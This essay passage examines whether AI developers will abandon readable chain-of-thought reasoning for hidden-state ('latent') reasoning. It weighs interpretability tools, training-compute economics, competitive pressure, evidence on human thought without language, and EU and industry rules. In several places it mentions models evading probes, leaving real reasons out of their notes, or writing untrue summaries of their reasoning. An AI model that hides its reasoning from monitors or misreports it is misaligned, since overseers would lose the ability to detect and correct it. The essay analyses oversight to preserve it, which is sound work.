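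Interviews with 25 people can't establish how fast oversight will deteriorate, and people who work on a risk may be more worried about it than others. But the institute's measurements later in the year supported their concern. The list also includes hidden states, which matters for Pachocki's plan. If they could also become harder to read, a developer can't treat them as a safe replacement for text.

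Tools that read a model's hidden states are not yet an adequate replacement for written reasoning, since their translations can be wrong and models can learn to evade probes. The Frontier Model Forum said in January that interpretability tools "do not yet meet this bar", meaning the level of insight that chains of thought provide. Written reasoning also helps researchers develop these tools, because they can compare what a tool finds in the hidden states with what the model wrote. A developer that gave up readable reasoning before these tools were developed would lose that comparison.

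Another reason for caution is that Pachocki's prediction is partly about his own company's decisions, since OpenAI chooses its architectures and what its training rewards. He seems aware of this, because he has warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

### The case for latent reasoning

Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, observe that most words in a chain of thought serve to make the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. Yet the model uses about the same amount of computation for each word. A model that reasons without words could in principle concentrate its computation on the hard parts of a problem.

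*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that a model able to reason in both hidden states and text must, in the long run, be at least as capable as a text-only model, because it can do everything the text-only model can and can also use hidden states whenever they work better. However, this holds only if adding hidden-state reasoning doesn't take resources away from other improvements. With a fixed budget, a company that spends more on training a model to reason in hidden states has less to spend on everything else.

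However, changes in how companies divide training computation may favour latent reasoning. Its main disadvantage is in pretraining, where an ordinary transformer can process a whole text at once. Companies used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 implied that the two were about equal. If a latent design doubled the computation needed for pretraining and left later training unchanged, the total would almost double under the old split (from 101 units to 201) but rise by only half under an equal split (from 2 to 3).

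Deeper models also take longer to process each batch of training examples, and companies rarely let a training run go on for more than six months, or about 16 million seconds. A model that takes 10 seconds per batch can learn from 1.6 million batches in that time, but if a model twice as deep takes 20 seconds, it gets through only 800,000. Larger batches can make up for this, but only to a point.

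Language may also be hard to improve on as a medium of reasoning for the work people want from AI. Nearly all the available training material is in words or code, and so is most of the output, such as emails and programs. The closer a model's concepts were to ordinary language, the less it would gain by reasoning without words, but it would have to translate any concepts that were very different.

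When the essay appeared, nobody had made latent reasoning work at scale, and its author could count that as evidence against the approach. OpenAI's reported use of looping in Astra weakens this argument against looped models. It does little to weaken the argument against long chains of vectors, because Pachocki's figure rules them out for Astra.

### "The text is already unfaithful"

Even if models often leave the real reasons out of their chains of thought, a monitor can learn a lot from an incomplete account, as METR found in its experiments with clues. Such omissions therefore don't show that little would be lost by giving up the text. The loss depends on how much less a monitor would detect without it, and in most of OpenAI's tests, monitors detected considerably less.

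Text has another advantage, even when it is incomplete. Linch (2026) points out in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that weaker but more trusted models can read it. A company that suspects its best model of hiding something can give that model's written reasoning to an older model. By contrast, the verbaliser that Anthropic built to translate hidden states starts out as a copy of the model under suspicion.

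The argument is stronger for tasks that a model can do without notes. For those tasks, notes that show no problem are weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and Korbak and colleagues warn against "a false sense of safety". As models become able to do more tasks without notes, giving up capability to keep reasoning in text will improve safety less than it does now.

### Whether competition will force a change

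Even people who value readable reasoning may doubt that companies will keep it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* calls it unlikely that companies would avoid latent reasoning for long if it made models much more capable. One commenter expects every developer to adopt it once the obvious problems in behaviour are fixed.

Both predictions hold only if the advantage is large. *SMELT* is the best-controlled comparison of looped and ordinary models, and its savings suggest that a company that refused to loop its models could catch up in predicting text by spending about 7% to 22% more on training. That is expensive, but a rich company could afford it for a while. The comparison doesn't measure what a looped model might gain on problems that need many steps, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how large that gain is at full scale.

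Competition is also a reason to make rules. If each company would prefer readable reasoning but fears that a rival will abandon it, a limit that applies to all of them removes that fear. The limit needs some means of checking compliance, because a company could gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. Redwood's verified reports would help with this for companies that agree to them, but not for a developer in a country that stayed outside the agreement.

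### The commercial value of readable notes

Companies have self-interested reasons to keep a model's reasoning in text. A developer can read it to find out why the model ignored an instruction, and then change the prompt. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* mentions that OpenAI has trained models on written reasoning about its safety rules, and that Anthropic's misuse filters read what a model writes. A commenter adds that a model might improve by finding the step where its written reasoning went wrong and training on a corrected version.

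These benefits are real but may not protect the kind of readability that overseers need. Most customers of OpenAI's reasoning models bought them without ever seeing the raw notes. Many would probably be satisfied with a clear summary, and a latent model could also write one, whether or not the summary was true. Someone fixing a badly worded prompt needs notes that reveal ordinary mistakes, but a company could have very good notes for that purpose and still miss a model that was hiding something.

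### People who think without words

If people can think without language, it may seem odd to require machines to reason in it. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, *Nature*, 2024) sets out the evidence that people can. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Other people have fluent language but impaired reasoning. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language respond strongly to sentences but show little activity during many kinds of reasoning.

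Personal accounts are less reliable but are consistent with this. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes Albert Einstein as saying that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, which used signs and images. It also cites a study that found no link between damaged inner speech and attention or self-control, but the study had only 11 patients and tested inner speech only by asking them to rhyme silently.

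This is decent evidence that an intelligent system can reason without words, and that latent reasoning could therefore work well. It doesn't show that latent reasoning would work better for language models, which learn mostly from text and have no equivalent of a childhood spent seeing and handling things. Many of the patients also used language for decades before losing it, so they may have learned through words some of what they can now do without them.

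The privacy of human thought is weak evidence about which form overseers should require of AI. Nobody can read a colleague's thoughts, and society manages this partly by requiring written reasons when a decision matters, as when judges write opinions and engineers document their calculations. People are also restrained by their limited speed and reach, their long track records and what they stand to lose if they are caught lying. An AI system that works much faster, in thousands of copies, lacks some of these restraints, so its overseers have a greater need for written reasoning.

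The title of the *Nature* paper suggests an argument for words. If language evolved mainly for passing thoughts to others, it is a sensible medium for reasoning that others have to check. But the same evidence gives reason for caution about explanations written afterwards. A mind that reasons without words could describe its reasoning wrongly, so an overseer could infer little about the accuracy of a latent model's report from its good English.

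### Commitments and rules in December 2026

The most specific rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says companies that sign the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

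These are the words in the Code and in two other documents that bear directly on readable reasoning:

| Source | Standing | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Measure 3.5 | Voluntary code | Independent evaluators get access to "the chains-of-thought", "if available" |
| European Commission, Measure 5.1 | Voluntary code | Possible safeguards include "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" |
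| European Commission, Measure 7.5 | Voluntary code | Companies might report "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry recommendation | "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" |
| Pachocki | OpenAI's own practice | "we have strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" |

None of them forbids a company to build a model that reasons in hidden states. Measure 3.5 covers chains of thought only "if available", so a company whose model writes none has none to hand over. The words in Measures 5.1 and 7.5 come from lists of examples, and the Code doesn't specify how much less legible a chain of thought must become before the change is worth reporting. The Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it prefers written reasoning only until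 interpretability tools provide similar insight.

Constantin says the Code turns the 2025 paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. That is roughly right, but Korbak and colleagues wanted companies to publish their results, while under the Code companies publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

Other parts of the Code may have more force, although they don't mention readable reasoning. Under Measure 7.2, a company has to explain why its model's risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update its report under Measure 7.6. In Wang, Pachocki and colleagues' study, OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". A company that relied on readable reasoning in this way would have good reason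 to list losing it as one of the conditions, and would then need a new justification if that happened.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls", within a system of self-regulation. Auditors could ask under such a plan how much of a model's reasoning they can read, but a general promise of audits and controls doesn't require a company to keep that reasoning in words.
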